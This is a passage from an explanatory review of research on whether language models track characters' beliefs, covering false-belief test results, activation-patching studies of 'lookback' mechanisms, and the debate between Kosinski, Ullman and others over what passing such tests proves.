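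Scores also varied with the subject of the story. In stories about the sale of healthcare products, models predicted actions almost as well as awareness, which the researchers suggest may be due to safety training. Three of the larger models judged actions somewhat better when the story involved an opaque container, perhaps because such stories resemble the Smarties task. Scores shouldn't vary in this way if one attributed belief governs all the answers, but they would if the models rely on familiarity with certain stories.

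### Fruit in a room and films at a festival

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that someone with a theory of how minds work should apply the same principles to different situations, and should be able to reason from beliefs to actions and from actions to beliefs. The theory needn't be a human one, since a model could have odd ideas about people and still apply them consistently.

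Their first task puts Jason in a room with a closed box beside him and a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has a belief about what is in each container, and he likes apples, oranges or both. The task is to predict which container he will open. The researchers combine 9 possible sets of beliefs, 3 preferences and 9 sets of actual contents to get 243 cases.

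The study compared GPT-4o's predictions with a simple rule meant to represent human reasoning, and did not test people. Under this rule, Jason opens the nearby box unless he thinks it contains only fruit he dislikes and expects something better in the basket.

The second task has the same structure. A visitor at a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90 minutes. Each is an action film, a romance or an action-romance, and the visitor has beliefs and preferences about these. The early film corresponds to the box and the late one to the basket.

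In a draft of the paper, Muchovej and colleagues report that GPT-4o agreed with the rule in 87.24% of the fruit cases but only 60.08% of the film cases. A model that always said "box" would have nearly matched the first figure, because the rule's answer is the box 85% of the time.

According to the draft, GPT-4o chose the nearer option 74.07% of the time and the earlier option 45.27% of the time. One can work out from these percentages where it went wrong, assuming that each case counts as one choice.

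| | Fruit | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the rule picks the far or late option | 36 | 36 |
| GPT-4o also picks it | 34 | 36 |
| Cases in which the rule picks the near or early option | 207 | 207 |
| GPT-4o picks the far or late one anyway | 29 | 97 |

GPT-4o hardly ever kept Jason at the box when he had reason to cross the room, and it always made the visitor wait when the rule called for waiting. Almost all of its errors added unnecessary effort or waiting. The worse result for films therefore seems to come more from weighing the wait differently than from failing to use beliefs.

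Some of those waits are sensible, because the two tasks aren't quite equivalent. Jason can take an apple from a container of mixed fruit and leave the oranges, but a visitor who dislikes romance can't remove it from an action-romance and might well wait for a pure action film. Someone who likes both genres might wait for a film that combines them. These two situations make up 36 cases, so they could explain at most about a third of the 97 departures from the rule.

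Muchovej and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's answers in one setting predicted its answers to the matching questions in the other, without assuming that either set was right. For actions, the correlation was 0.48, where 1 would mean a perfect match. When the model was given an action and had to infer the character's state of mind, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for likes and dislikes, and 0.39 when it inferred both at once. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract model of minds. But the correlation for beliefs, which matters most for false-belief questions, is fairly high.

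Their last check is whether GPT-4o's explanations agree with its own predictions. For beliefs it works like this:

1. The model learns what Jason likes, what is in the containers and which one he opened, and infers what he believed.
2. The researchers look up what the model predicts for someone with that belief and those preferences.
3. They count the inference as consistent if the prediction matches the container that Jason opened.

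In the fruit task, the draft gives 77.55% consistency for inferred beliefs, 57.6% for likes and dislikes, and 55.56% for the two combined. For films, the figures are 81.13%, 83.45% and 88.89%. Random choices of a state of mind would match about half the time, so the last two fruit results are close to chance. The combined results appear to rest on only 18 questions per setting.

Even a perfectly consistent reasoner may not have been able to get a perfect score. If Jason likes both fruits, no belief would make him cross the room under the human-like rule, so no inferred belief can explain why he did. The reasoner would lose marks on such cases unless the researchers removed them.

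They also applied a stricter check based on Bayes' rule, which works out how probable each state of mind becomes once someone has acted:

P(*m* | *a*, *n*) ∝ P(*a*, *n* | *m*) × P(*m*)

Here *m* is the belief or preference to infer, *a* is the action and *n* is whatever else is known about the character's mind. GPT-4o's predictions imply a probability for each possible belief, which the researchers compared with the probabilities the model gave when asked directly. The match was far from perfect in both settings. People don't follow Bayes' rule exactly either, so the researchers' more lenient check is useful.

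Muchovej and colleagues describe GPT-4o's predictions and inferences as "unrelated", which seems too strong given that more than 80% of the film inferences passed the lenient check. GPT-4o was also more consistent on films than on fruit, even though it agreed less with the human-like rule on films, so inconsistency and departure from the rule are separate faults. The study tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. The researchers expect other language models to do similarly.

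### Asking about the character who moved the wine

A simpler check is to change the name in the wine story's last sentence from David to Marta, who should always look in the fridge. As noted earlier, the word "thinks" and David's absence both affect the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's answer about her.

Rivière and colleagues estimated that changing "goes to get" to "thinks" shifted the log-odds towards the garage by 3.19, which multiplies the odds of "garage" by about nine. David's missing the move shifted them by a further 1.35, multiplying the odds by about two and a half. Neither change gives Marta any reason to look in the garage. When the sentence was about what Marta "thinks", the model on average preferred the outdated place. Of the other models in the study, only the smallest, with 14 million parameters, made the same mistake.

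To find out whether the model had followed the story at all, the researchers replaced the last sentence with one of four statements about the facts. For a story about a shovel, they were:

| Sentence to complete | Right answer | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the story, John put the shovel in the | toolbox | Mostly right |
| At the end of the story, the shovel was in the | van | Mostly right |
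| The person who moved the shovel to the van was | the other character | Mostly right |
| The person who put the shovel in the toolbox was | John | Mostly wrong |

The first two results are informative because the questions require opposite answers about the same story, so a model with a fixed preference for one place would get one of them wrong. The model could also report where the object had been and where it ended up. It usually learned to do this earlier in training than it learned to answer the belief questions, as one would expect if answering those questions depends on tracking these facts.

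For the two questions about people, however, the model favored the mover's name both times. A model that always named the mover would get one question right and the other wrong. This could explain what Rivière and colleagues find striking, that the model can identify the mover while misjudging what the mover believes. Its success on the third question is therefore no evidence that it knew who did what. The preference isn't simply for a frequent or recent name, at least in the false-belief wine story, where David's name occurs more often than Marta's and comes last.

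The wording of the questions doesn't seem to be the cause either. The results were similar when both sentences used "put" and differed only in the place.

This makes the model's correct answers about David look less like belief tracking. David knows about the garage because he put the wine there. A model that answers "garage" but says Marta first put the wine there gets the fact that explains his belief wrong. It could still have accounted for David's absence during the move, so the error doesn't prove that it ignored his information entirely. But together with the answers about Marta, the error suggests that the model has the places right and links people to them only weakly.

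### Harder questions, slips and inconsistent people

A model can give inconsistent answers without using a shortcut, because questions about the same belief can differ in difficulty. To judge whether Mary acted reasonably, a model needs some idea of what people can be blamed for as well as what she knows, so it might infer her ignorance correctly and still answer wrongly. A generally unreliable model will also contradict itself by accident, as people do.

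The four designs differ in how well they deal with these objections:

| Test | Differences in difficulty | Random mistakes | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM | Partly: the same knowledge in several formats, plus questions about the facts | Partly: agreement across questions about each person | 11 students, 32 sets |
| SimpleToM | Partly: reworded questions and reminders | Partly: some scores far below chance | More consistent than the models, according to the researchers |
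| Fruit and films | Partly: matched cases, except for mixed films | Partly: probabilities instead of single replies | None |
| Questions about Marta and the facts | Best: only the name changes, and the facts give the answer | Partly: errors follow the verb and David's absence | None for these questions |

Difficulty can't explain the mistakes about Marta. The question about her has the same length and grammar as the one about David, and it is easier, since a model can answer it just by saying where the wine is. Difficulty is a more plausible explanation for the mistakes on SimpleToM. Gu and colleagues reworded the question about reasonableness for three models, and none scored above 30% on any version, so a single unlucky phrase doesn't explain the low scores. But the question may still be harder than the one about awareness.

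Random mistakes are a poor explanation for scores of 10% or 17.7% on questions with two options. They are a more plausible explanation for GPT-4's results on FANToM, where it answered 12.3% of the sets correctly in June 2023 and 4.1% in October, although the researchers list the same version for both tests. None of the four studies compares how often a model contradicts itself across different questions with how often it does so when asked the identical question twice. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of a moderate inconsistency is specific to beliefs.

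The evidence for the human comparison is also weaker than it should be. The students' 87.5% on FANToM amounts to 28 of 32 sets, and they didn't have to answer the yes-or-no questions that the models did. Still, their three scores are close together, unlike GPT-4's. In SimpleToM, the researchers discarded every story on which their annotators disagreed, which favors people. People can also lose track of the facts, as many participants in the 2023 wine-story study did when they answered from memory.

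Only SimpleToM includes a model as recent as GPT-5, so the other three tests provide no direct evidence about current systems. The question about Marta would be the easiest to repeat because it needs no new stories. A model that writes out its reasoning could take into account that she moved the wine herself.

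## Evidence from inside the models

Two procedures can give the same answer to every question in a test and still work differently. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. One procedure goes straight from Carla's name to the word "coffee". Another works out that the answer is the second drink in the story, then looks up that drink. Both answer "coffee", so asking questions about the story cannot distinguish them. But if someone could change "second drink" to "first drink" partway through the second procedure, it would answer "beer", whereas the first procedure has no such step to change.

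Researchers can read and overwrite an open-weight model's internal states as it runs. The experiment with the "think" vector used this access to study the verb. The studies below look for the steps inside the model that connect a character to what that character believes.

### Copying a state from one story into another

Activation patching copies a model's hidden state, at a chosen token and layer, from one run into another, and checks whether the answer changes. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, include a small example:

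1. The model reads about Bob's bottle of beer and Carla's cup of coffee. Asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, it answers "beer". The researchers save its hidden state for "Bob".
2. The model reads the same story with David in Bob's place. The question is still about Bob, who no longer appears, so the model answers "unknown".
3. The researchers run the second story again, but overwrite the state for "Bob" with the saved one.
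4. The model now answers "beer".

The saved state therefore contains information that lets the model connect the question to the story. That information could be the word "beer" itself or the fact that Bob is the first person mentioned. This example can't distinguish the two, because the first drink is beer in both stories.

A simpler method, called probing, trains a small classifier to read information from the model's hidden states. A probe may find information that the model never uses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws this contrast between probing and patching, and credits patching with "definitive causal claims". *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) is more cautious, which seems right, because a successful patch shows only that a state contributes to the answer for the chosen stories and measure. It does not fully explain what the model does.

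### First person, first container, first drink

Prakash and colleagues wrote their own stories, because changing one detail of an existing test story often makes the rest incoherent. In each story in their dataset, CausalToM, two people in a restaurant or a similar place each fill one opaque container. Under the rules in the prompt, a character forms a belief only by doing something or observing it, and the model should answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container.

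Most of the work is on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta, which answered 95% of the questions correctly when the text didn't specify who could see whom and 92% when it did. Many other models did much worse, including Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, which scored 53% and 39%. The patching experiments use 80 pairs of stories and only questions that the model answers correctly, so they describe how it succeeds, not its errors.

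According to the researchers, the model numbers the people, containers and drinks in order of appearance and answers by matching these numbers. They call each match a "lookback". It works a bit like a cloakroom ticket, with one copy of the number on the coat and one in the owner's hand. Because the question comes after the story, the model stores the numbers next to the information it may need, and the question then supplies the second copy.

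For Bob's bottle, the steps run as follows through the model's 80 layers:

| Step | What the hidden state holds | Where | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Bob is the first person, the bottle the first container | At those words in the story | 20–34 |
| Bind | First person, first container and first drink belong together | At "beer" | 33–38 |
| Match the question | The answer is the first drink | At the last token of the prompt | 34–52 |
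| Look up the word | The answer is "beer" | At the last token of the prompt | After 56 |

The best evidence is a patch whose result matches neither of the two original answers. In the first story, the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the right answer is "coffee". In the other story, the order is reversed and the drinks are new, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the state at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, as it would if the state already contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer". The state at those layers must have represented something like "the first drink", which is beer in the coffee story.

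Another experiment kept a story's words the same and changed only the model's internal labels for their order. The researchers took two stories with the same sentences in a different order, so that "beer" came first in one and second in the other. In the story where "beer" came first, they replaced the model's internal state at "beer" with its state at the same word in the reversed story, and did the same for "coffee". The question still led the model to look for the second person and the second container, but the "second" label was now attached to "beer", so the model's answer changed from "coffee" to "beer".

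The numbering account also predicts when an intervention should leave the answer unchanged. If researchers swap the numbers at the names and containers and let the model continue, both copies of each number change together and still match, so the answer should stay the same, and it mostly did. When the researchers held the states at the two drinks fixed, so that only one copy changed, the answer switched. A vague account based on "information flow" would not have predicted both results.

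### When Bob can watch Carla

The second set of stories adds two sentences, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob should now know about the coffee, and Carla should still know nothing about the beer.

Prakash and colleagues took a story in which the character couldn't see the other's action and patched in states from a version in which the character could. If the model uses that information, its answer should change from "unknown" to the drink. Whether it did depended on where and when they patched:

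| Tokens whose states they replaced | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Those in the sentences about who can observe whom | 10–23 |
| Those in the question and answer prompt | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, replacing either set alone had no effect, while replacing both worked. One would expect this pattern from another lookback, in which one copy of a label stays at the sentence about observing and the other goes to the question, because changing only one copy would make them mismatch.

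What the model retrieves with this label is less clear. Prakash and colleagues blocked the model from attending to parts of the story and found signs that it retrieves the number for the person being watched, which would let it find Carla's drink when asked about Bob. They call this speculative because stories with two people leave too few alternatives to check.

These results rule out a pure answer prior on these stories, as the model's accuracy already had. Each story supports four questions, one for each pairing of person and container. Without the sentences about who can see whom, the correct answers are "beer", "coffee" and "unknown" twice, so a fixed answer gets at most half of them right. Patching also shows that the model's correct answers depend on who did what and who could see whom, which is evidence of belief tracking as defined here.

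But no character in these stories has a false belief. Each container is filled once, and a character either knows what is in it or has no idea, like Kailey in the FANToM conversation about the dog. The model never has to keep track of a belief that is no longer true. The prompt also states that people know what they observe, and the text states who observes what, so the model doesn't need to make the inference that GPT-4 had so much trouble with when the containers were transparent.

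### More natural stories and larger casts

Prakash and colleagues ran some of the same tests on BigToM, whose stories include real false beliefs, such as Mei's belief that an empty oyster holds a pearl. They paired stories in which the character noticed the change with stories in which the character didn't, and copied states between them. This switched Llama's answer to the other state of affairs, at layers similar to those in the restaurant stories. Replacing the state at the last token between layers 33 and 51 again moved the model's answer to the first or second option in the story it was given. In one case it answered "oat milk" instead of "almond milk", although the replacement state came from a story about a book with a thrilling plot.

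The researchers call this preliminary because BigToM's stories allowed only some of the experiments. The same kind of information seemed to be stored in different parts of the hidden state in the two sets of stories, so the part identified using the restaurant stories would not work on BigToM. Prakash and colleagues leave open whether the model uses one procedure with two ways of storing its results or learned similar procedures separately for different kinds of text.

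BigToM also can't rule out that models follow a rule of naming the last state if the character notices the event and the first if not. A number that means "first" or "second", depending on whether the character noticed, is what a model following that rule would need. The internal evidence therefore fits both the rule and a more general ability to track beliefs.

The models' limits were clearer in stories with one more person and container. Llama-3-70B, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-14B had all done well with two people, and patching had shown the same steps in each. With three people, they still did well on stories that didn't mention observing, and patching, done only on Qwen this time, showed the same steps again. But none of the three consistently solved the version in which some characters could watch others, so however they process the sentences about observing, that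 processing did not extend reliably from two people to three.

Numbering becomes less reliable in longer texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", then asked who loves pie. With 20 pairs, the position of a pair governed the answer near the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. There, the models relied more on the words themselves, either finding the pair that contained the queried word or following a direct pointer to the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the lookback study had used only two or three groups of items. Their own lists don't involve beliefs, but the results suggest that in a story with many characters, "first" and "second" would be only part of how a model finds the right person's information.

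### One place for the colour, another for whose colour it is

Steele and colleagues asked where a model separates a belief from the facts. Besides the painted-cup stories described earlier, they used texts that state both, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

As with the painted cups, the researchers varied the order of the sentences and avoided the usual plot. They also included two colours, so that a model couldn't succeed by copying the only one in the text. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% when the text had one colour and 28% when it had two. The worked examples they gave base models used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test, so the models couldn't just copy the format.

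The researchers used a search method called Distributed Alignment Search to find the relevant part of the hidden state. It looks for a small set of directions in the state that best changes the answer when copied from one text to another. If Anna believes the cup is blue, but copying this part from a text about red makes the model answer "red", the part presumably holds the colour.

They report two main results, both on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo 2 families:

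- The colour sits in a shared "slot". A part of the state found by searching on questions about Anna's belief also changed answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of the effect it had on its own kind of question.
- A separate part, at the end of the question, acts as a "router" that selects which colour the model reads out. Copying this part from a text about another object in another colour switched the answer between Anna's colour and the real colour in 100% of cases. It never brought in the colour from the other text.

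So the model seems to store "blue" in much the same way whether it is a fact or somebody's belief, and to separate the two when it processes the question. The slot also seems to hold beliefs that the model has to infer. In base models, a part found using beliefs stated in the text also controlled beliefs inferred from what a character saw, and vice versa, at 74% to 97% of full strength. The inferred beliefs also depended on the right premise. Changing which painter Carol had seen made Qwen2.5-7B switch colours 99% of the time.

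A flexible enough search method will find some part of a network that can be made to fit almost any hypothesis. The researchers therefore restricted the search to simple directions, tested the result on new items and compared it with random parts of the same size. They also removed the router during normal runs instead of copying it. In OLMo 2 7B, this reduced accuracy on Anna's belief from 96% to zero, and removing the matching router for reality reduced accuracy on reality from 100% to 2%. Removing a random part had almost no effect. These results are good evidence that the model normally uses these directions.

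The same study shows why a probe alone wouldn't have been enough. A probe could identify with perfect accuracy whether a colour word came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence, using the model's internal state at that word. But the slot that controlled the answer did not encode this difference.

The router may have little to do with beliefs as such. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested sentences about paintings ("In the painting, the cup is green"), dreams, films, the past and hypothetical cases. A router found with one kind of sentence had 71% to 89% of its full effect on the others, and belief did not stand out. The models seem to have a general way of tracking which context a statement belongs to. People may do something similar, so this needn't count against belief tracking. But choosing between "Anna believes" and "in reality" when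 the text states both is a much simpler task than working out what David missed.

The texts that state both colours also have only one believer, whose belief is always false. A model could therefore complete "Anna thinks" with the colour that isn't in the reality sentence, without tracking whose belief it is. Adding a second character who believes the cup is green would reveal this shortcut. In one Qwen model, though, the router found with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it does respond to more than one verb.

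### The gap between 3 and 7 billion parameters

Three models of about 3 billion parameters failed the painted-cup stories in different ways, so Steele and colleagues take 7 billion as the smallest size at which they can study the mechanism. Qwen was the only model family they tested on both sides of that boundary, so the comparison partly confounds size with family.

The boundary also depends on the prompt. Given four worked examples, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 87% on the painted cups regardless of order, so its earlier failure was partly a failure to identify the task. When one text contained both a belief and conflicting facts, worked examples did not help and instead led the small model to use a strategy that depended on sentence order.

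The number also does not hold for other stories. On CausalToM, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 28% before instruction tuning and 95% after it, and several larger models from other families scored under 60%. Little can be inferred from a model's size about whether it can track beliefs unless one also knows the story, the prompt and how its developers trained it.

### Beliefs about beliefs

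Steele and colleagues extended the test to nested beliefs. Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model completes "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". Base models up to 32 billion parameters usually answered "red", the real colour. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9% as a base model and 94% after instruction tuning. When the prompt spelled out the two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, base models with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored about 100%, so they could combine the steps with that help.

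In the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, the slot for nested beliefs was nearly interchangeable with the slot for ordinary ones. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model applies the same mechanism again. But the right answer to what Anna thinks Ben believes was also what Ben believed, so a model could ignore "Anna thinks", answer the rest correctly and use the same slot. To test between these explanations, they used stories with three colours, in which Anna is wrong about Ben's belief. In these stories, one 14-billion-parameter base model had a separate router for the nested question, which is evidence against the simpler explanation, but only for that model. They present all their results on nested beliefs as preliminary.

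In another version, somebody moves an object. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored between 57% and 65% on it, down from 88% on the version with cups, and its accuracy depended heavily on which place the text mentioned first. A model near the size limit can apparently handle one kind of story but guess from the order in which places are mentioned in another.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in longer narratives, with up to five levels of belief. It calls a question shortcut-solvable if its answer matches the answer to a simpler one, such as what the last person named believes or where the object really is. With written reasoning switched off, on questions with at least two levels, Gemma 4 31B got 64% of the shortcut-solvable ones right and Qwen3-32B got 56%, while both got about 10% of the rest.

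Researchers blocked each model from attending to one paragraph at a time to see what its answers depended on. When an answer was correct, hiding the paragraph that settled the full question lowered the answer's probability by a factor of more than 100,000, while hiding the paragraphs relevant only to simpler questions had far less effect. Many wrong answers matched the answer to a shorter question. In 81% of these cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen, the most important paragraph was the one that settled that shorter question. Hiding the paragraph the model should have used made almost no difference to these wrong answers.

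This is direct evidence that current models use a shortcut, on stories much less regular than the restaurant scenes. The same models can also use the right evidence, since they did so when they succeeded. Twenty people who couldn't reread the stories scored 7% on the fourth-level questions, so a model's failure at that level is weak evidence that it lacks beliefs about beliefs altogether.

None of these studies patched a model while it read one of Ullman's edited stories, where the usual plot and the character's information suggest different answers. The restaurant stories, in which every container is opaque, would be easy to adapt. A researcher could make Carla's cup transparent, let Bob look at it, and check whether the model produces the same internal label as it does after "Bob can observe Carla's actions". If it did, the lookback would respond to what Bob can see, and not just to an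 explicit statement that he can see it.

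## What a pass or a failure can prove

Patching can identify the steps that produce a model's answer, but outsiders can't patch a closed model. Most of the evidence about false-belief stories consists of test scores, and researchers have disagreed since early 2023 about what those scores show.

### Kosinski's dilemma

Psychologists take a child's success on false-belief tasks as evidence of theory of mind. In Ullman's paraphrase, Kosinski argues that once language models pass the same tasks, consistency requires us either to accept that the tests are valid and concede that the models have theory of mind, or to deny that they have it and re-examine the tests. Ullman reads Kosinski as taking the first option.

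Much of the argument's force comes from a double standard in how people judge children and programs. Someone who credits a six-year-old with understanding false beliefs after a few puppet shows, but not a program that answered all sixteen questions correctly on each of thirty tasks, has to explain the difference. Kosinski also argues that the ability is to be expected, because people constantly write about what others believe and want, and a program trained to predict their sentences would do better if it could work out those beliefs. Other abilities have appeared without anyone planning them, such as counting in models trained to process images.

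Kosinski is more cautious in the revised version of his study. He calls the ability "ToM-like" and accepts that later research may invalidate the tasks. He adds that a machine that behaves *as if* it had theory of mind would matter even to people who deny that it has one, and notes that Alan Turing thought the distinction made no practical difference.

The second option may also require giving up less than it seems to. Hedger and Fabricius had already questioned what false-belief tasks show about children, for reasons unrelated to computers. Researchers could conclude that tests without true-belief controls overstate the abilities of some children and some models, and keep using the better-controlled tests for both.

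### The same test, given to a child and to a model

Ullman argued in 2023 that the models of the time didn't really pass false-belief tests, but he thought it quite possible that later ones would pass on both the classic stories and various edited versions of them. Even if they did, he thinks, one could consistently trust the tests for children while doubting them for models.

Ullman argues that we judge minds by more than their outputs. If a sensor triggers a recording of "have a nice day", we can ignore it, but ignoring a person who says the same words would be rude. He cites Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it. Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up each reply in an enormous stored list of sensible conversations. Its replies could be as good as a person's, but the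 intelligence in them would belong to whoever compiled the list.

Children receive far less language than a model does, and we have reason to think that they are built differently. A child who passes is therefore less likely to have got there by absorbing thousands of similar stories. Bayes' rule makes this more exact:

odds of the ability after a pass = odds before × *P*(pass | ability) / *P*(pass | no ability)

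The table uses invented numbers to show how this works. It assumes that anyone with the ability passes 90% of the time.

| | Chance of passing without the ability | Probability of the ability after a pass, if it was 50% before | The same, if it was 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Model that has read many similar stories | 60% | 60% | 14% |

Ullman's claim about validity concerns the first column of numbers. A pass is weaker evidence of an ability when there are more ways to pass without it. This claim can be tested and addressed with good controls, because a model that relies on a shortcut is less likely to pass a test that balances the cues. Kosinski's true-belief stories are controls of this kind. He writes that a subject who attributes a false belief in those stories may be guessing, may have misunderstood the story, or may show that the original task can be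 solved without tracking mental states.

The last column corresponds to a separate argument for starting out sceptical. Ullman points out that people readily see minds where there are none, much as they see faces in clouds, so he would strongly presume at first that a model lacks theory of mind. He still believes that silicon could in principle reproduce any human mental ability. A low starting probability doesn't show that a particular test is bad, and enough good evidence should overcome it.

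### Is the simpler explanation always a shortcut?

In a 2025 letter in *PNAS*, which also published Kosinski's study, Pang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from research on animals. They cite Morgan's Canon, the rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty when a lower one could explain it. They acknowledge that the rule may lack justification and that the opposite mistake, overlooking what simple association can do, is also a problem.

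It is hard to say which explanation is simpler for a language model. The rule "name the first hiding place" is simpler than belief tracking, but a list of separate rules for absent characters, phone calls, labels and cameras could be more complicated than one procedure that tracks who knows what. The canon favours a shortcut most clearly when one short rule accounts for the whole pattern of answers.

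Because performance on these tasks rose so suddenly, Pang and colleagues suspect that developers explicitly trained or engineered newer models to solve them. They predict that such a model would attribute false beliefs too readily to characters in similar stories, for example when the container is transparent. Ullman, Shapira and their colleagues had already found mistakes of this kind. These mistakes don't prove explicit training, though, because a model could also make them if it had learned the plot from ordinary text or failed to infer what the character can see.

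The letter also says that models learn from text by people who have theory of mind, so they might pass by recognising patterns in that text. Kosinski starts from almost the same fact and concludes that models might have acquired theory of mind itself. Because the fact is consistent with both explanations, it can't show which is right. Pang and colleagues propose testing models on tasks with radically different patterns, not just new names and objects. They think it may be premature to attribute genuine theory of mind to models, but they don't rule it out.

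### When one failure outweighs a hundred passes

Ullman argues that a few failures can matter more than a high average. Suppose a machine correctly answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then completely fails on 213 × 261. Its average is over 99%, but it has probably memorised small products, because a general method of multiplication should also work on larger numbers.

A single wrong answer wouldn't show that a machine has only a table of small products and can't do long multiplication. Somebody who knows long multiplication can still get 213 × 261 wrong, since it takes about fifteen steps, including nine single-digit products and several additions. A person who gets each step right 95% of the time would get only 0.95^15, or 46%, of such problems right. A machine with only the table would get almost none right. One wrong answer therefore favours the table explanation by less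 than two to one, while ten wrong answers to ten different long products favour it by about 500 to one.

The kind of mistake also helps show whether someone has a general procedure for multiplication. A person whose procedure is unreliable might slip on one step and write 55,493 instead of 55,593. They would also do better with paper, get some long products right and gradually get worse as the numbers grew. Consistent failure on everything outside a familiar range, even with the steps made easier, suggests that someone has no general procedure.

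One correct answer to 213 × 261 would nearly refute the small table, because a five-digit product is hard to guess. Most false-belief stories offer only two plausible answers, so a single correct answer, such as one about David's wine, refutes very little. But a model that always applied the usual plot would get every story of a certain kind wrong, which an unreliable belief tracker would be unlikely to do. GPT-4's scores of zero on two kinds of edit are therefore much stronger evidence of a rule than GPT-3.5's transparent-bag answer, which an extra space could reverse.

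A model might also have a general procedure but not use it. A person who knows how to multiply may still recite the wrong answer to a question that looks familiar. Claude's summary of the flower story, which labels it a "classic false belief task", could describe a similar mistake. Such a failure shows that the model did not apply the procedure to that story, but it does not show that the model never could.

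The analogy is also weak because 213 × 261 tests multiplication and has one undisputed answer, whereas a story with a transparent container also requires an inference about what someone can see, and its wording may allow more than one answer. Adults failed half of the edited transfer stories that Strachan and colleagues gave them. If any failure on a "trivial" edit proved a lack of theory of mind, those adults would lack it too.

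### The same answers or the same computation

In 2025 Ullman returned to the problem with Jennifer Hu and Felix Sosa. They think much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in what it means to "have" theory of mind. Suppose a person sees an action *A* and attributes a mental state *M* by some procedure *f*. Given the same action, a model produces *M*′ by a procedure *f*′. A researcher can ask whether the answers match (*M* = *M*′) or whether the procedures do (*f* = *f*′).

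Most studies that credit models with theory of mind compare models' answers with people's, while most that deny it edit the test questions to argue that models and people use different procedures. Both can be right, because different procedures can produce the same answers. Hu and colleagues prefer to compare procedures because nobody can list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible, just as nobody could test multiplication by listing every product.

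Psychologists don't agree on how people work out what others are thinking. People might reason backwards from a general theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, imagine what they would do themselves, or read some mental states more directly from what they see. Hu and colleagues note that people may even use a lookup table for some multiplication. It is therefore unclear which computation a model would have to use to match people.

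That demand is also too strong for the shortcut hypothesis. A calculator works out a product from the two numbers, though not the way a schoolchild does. A model that derived David's answer from what he had seen would be tracking his belief, even if it did so by numbering people and places as no human does. Muchovej and colleagues take this intermediate position when they look for a coherent model of minds that needn't resemble ours. *Artificial theory of mind in large language models* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses "artificial theory of mind" for an ability that resembles the human one in performance but has a different internal process. This definition avoids Kosinski's dilemma but doesn't settle whether the process tracks beliefs or follows a shortcut.

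Likeness to people can't settle whether a model uses a shortcut either. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 did better than adults on sixth-order inferences, which involve six nested mental states. That is a difference from people, but hardly a sign of a shortcut. When models' and people's answers do match, the causes may still differ. *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026), which concerns reasoning in general, objects to the inference that models reason like people because the length of their written reasoning predicts human reaction times. Similarly, the word "thinks" shifts people's answers about as much as it shifts the median open model's, but possibly for different reasons.

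### Right or wrong for the wrong reasons

Whichever definition one chooses, the test has to measure it. Hu and colleagues call one way of passing "training away". For example, a multiplication program might only look up stored answers, and its developer might add the correct product whenever it fails. Its score would keep rising, but the program would never learn to multiply. A company could do the same for a language model with published false-belief stories.

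*Playing repeated games with large language models* mentions that GPT-4 did well on variants that GPT-3.5 had handled poorly. Outsiders can't tell how much of such a gain comes from better reasoning and how much from training on the published failures.

Ullman declined to publish a systematic generator of edits because later models could train on its output, and he apologised in a footnote for the effect his own examples might have on future tests. Hu and colleagues recommend using openly available models that no longer change, although the stories may still be in such a model's training data.

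Models can also fail for reasons unrelated to beliefs. In one of Shapira and colleagues' edited stories, a hard drive full of audio files is "confusingly" labeled "video files", and an engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The word "confusingly" leads readers to think somebody will be confused, which works against the expected answer. Even a true and trivial detail can mislead. If a story adds that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, readers may wonder why the detail was included and conclude that she has to rely on the label.

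Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state what each test requires besides theory of mind, add controls for it, and measure how people do. They make an exception for products that could harm users, where the strictest edited tests may be appropriate because a failure does damage whatever its cause. If, as Kosinski argues, behaving as if one had theory of mind is what matters in practice, then every failure to behave that way matters too.

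### A cue can interfere with an ability

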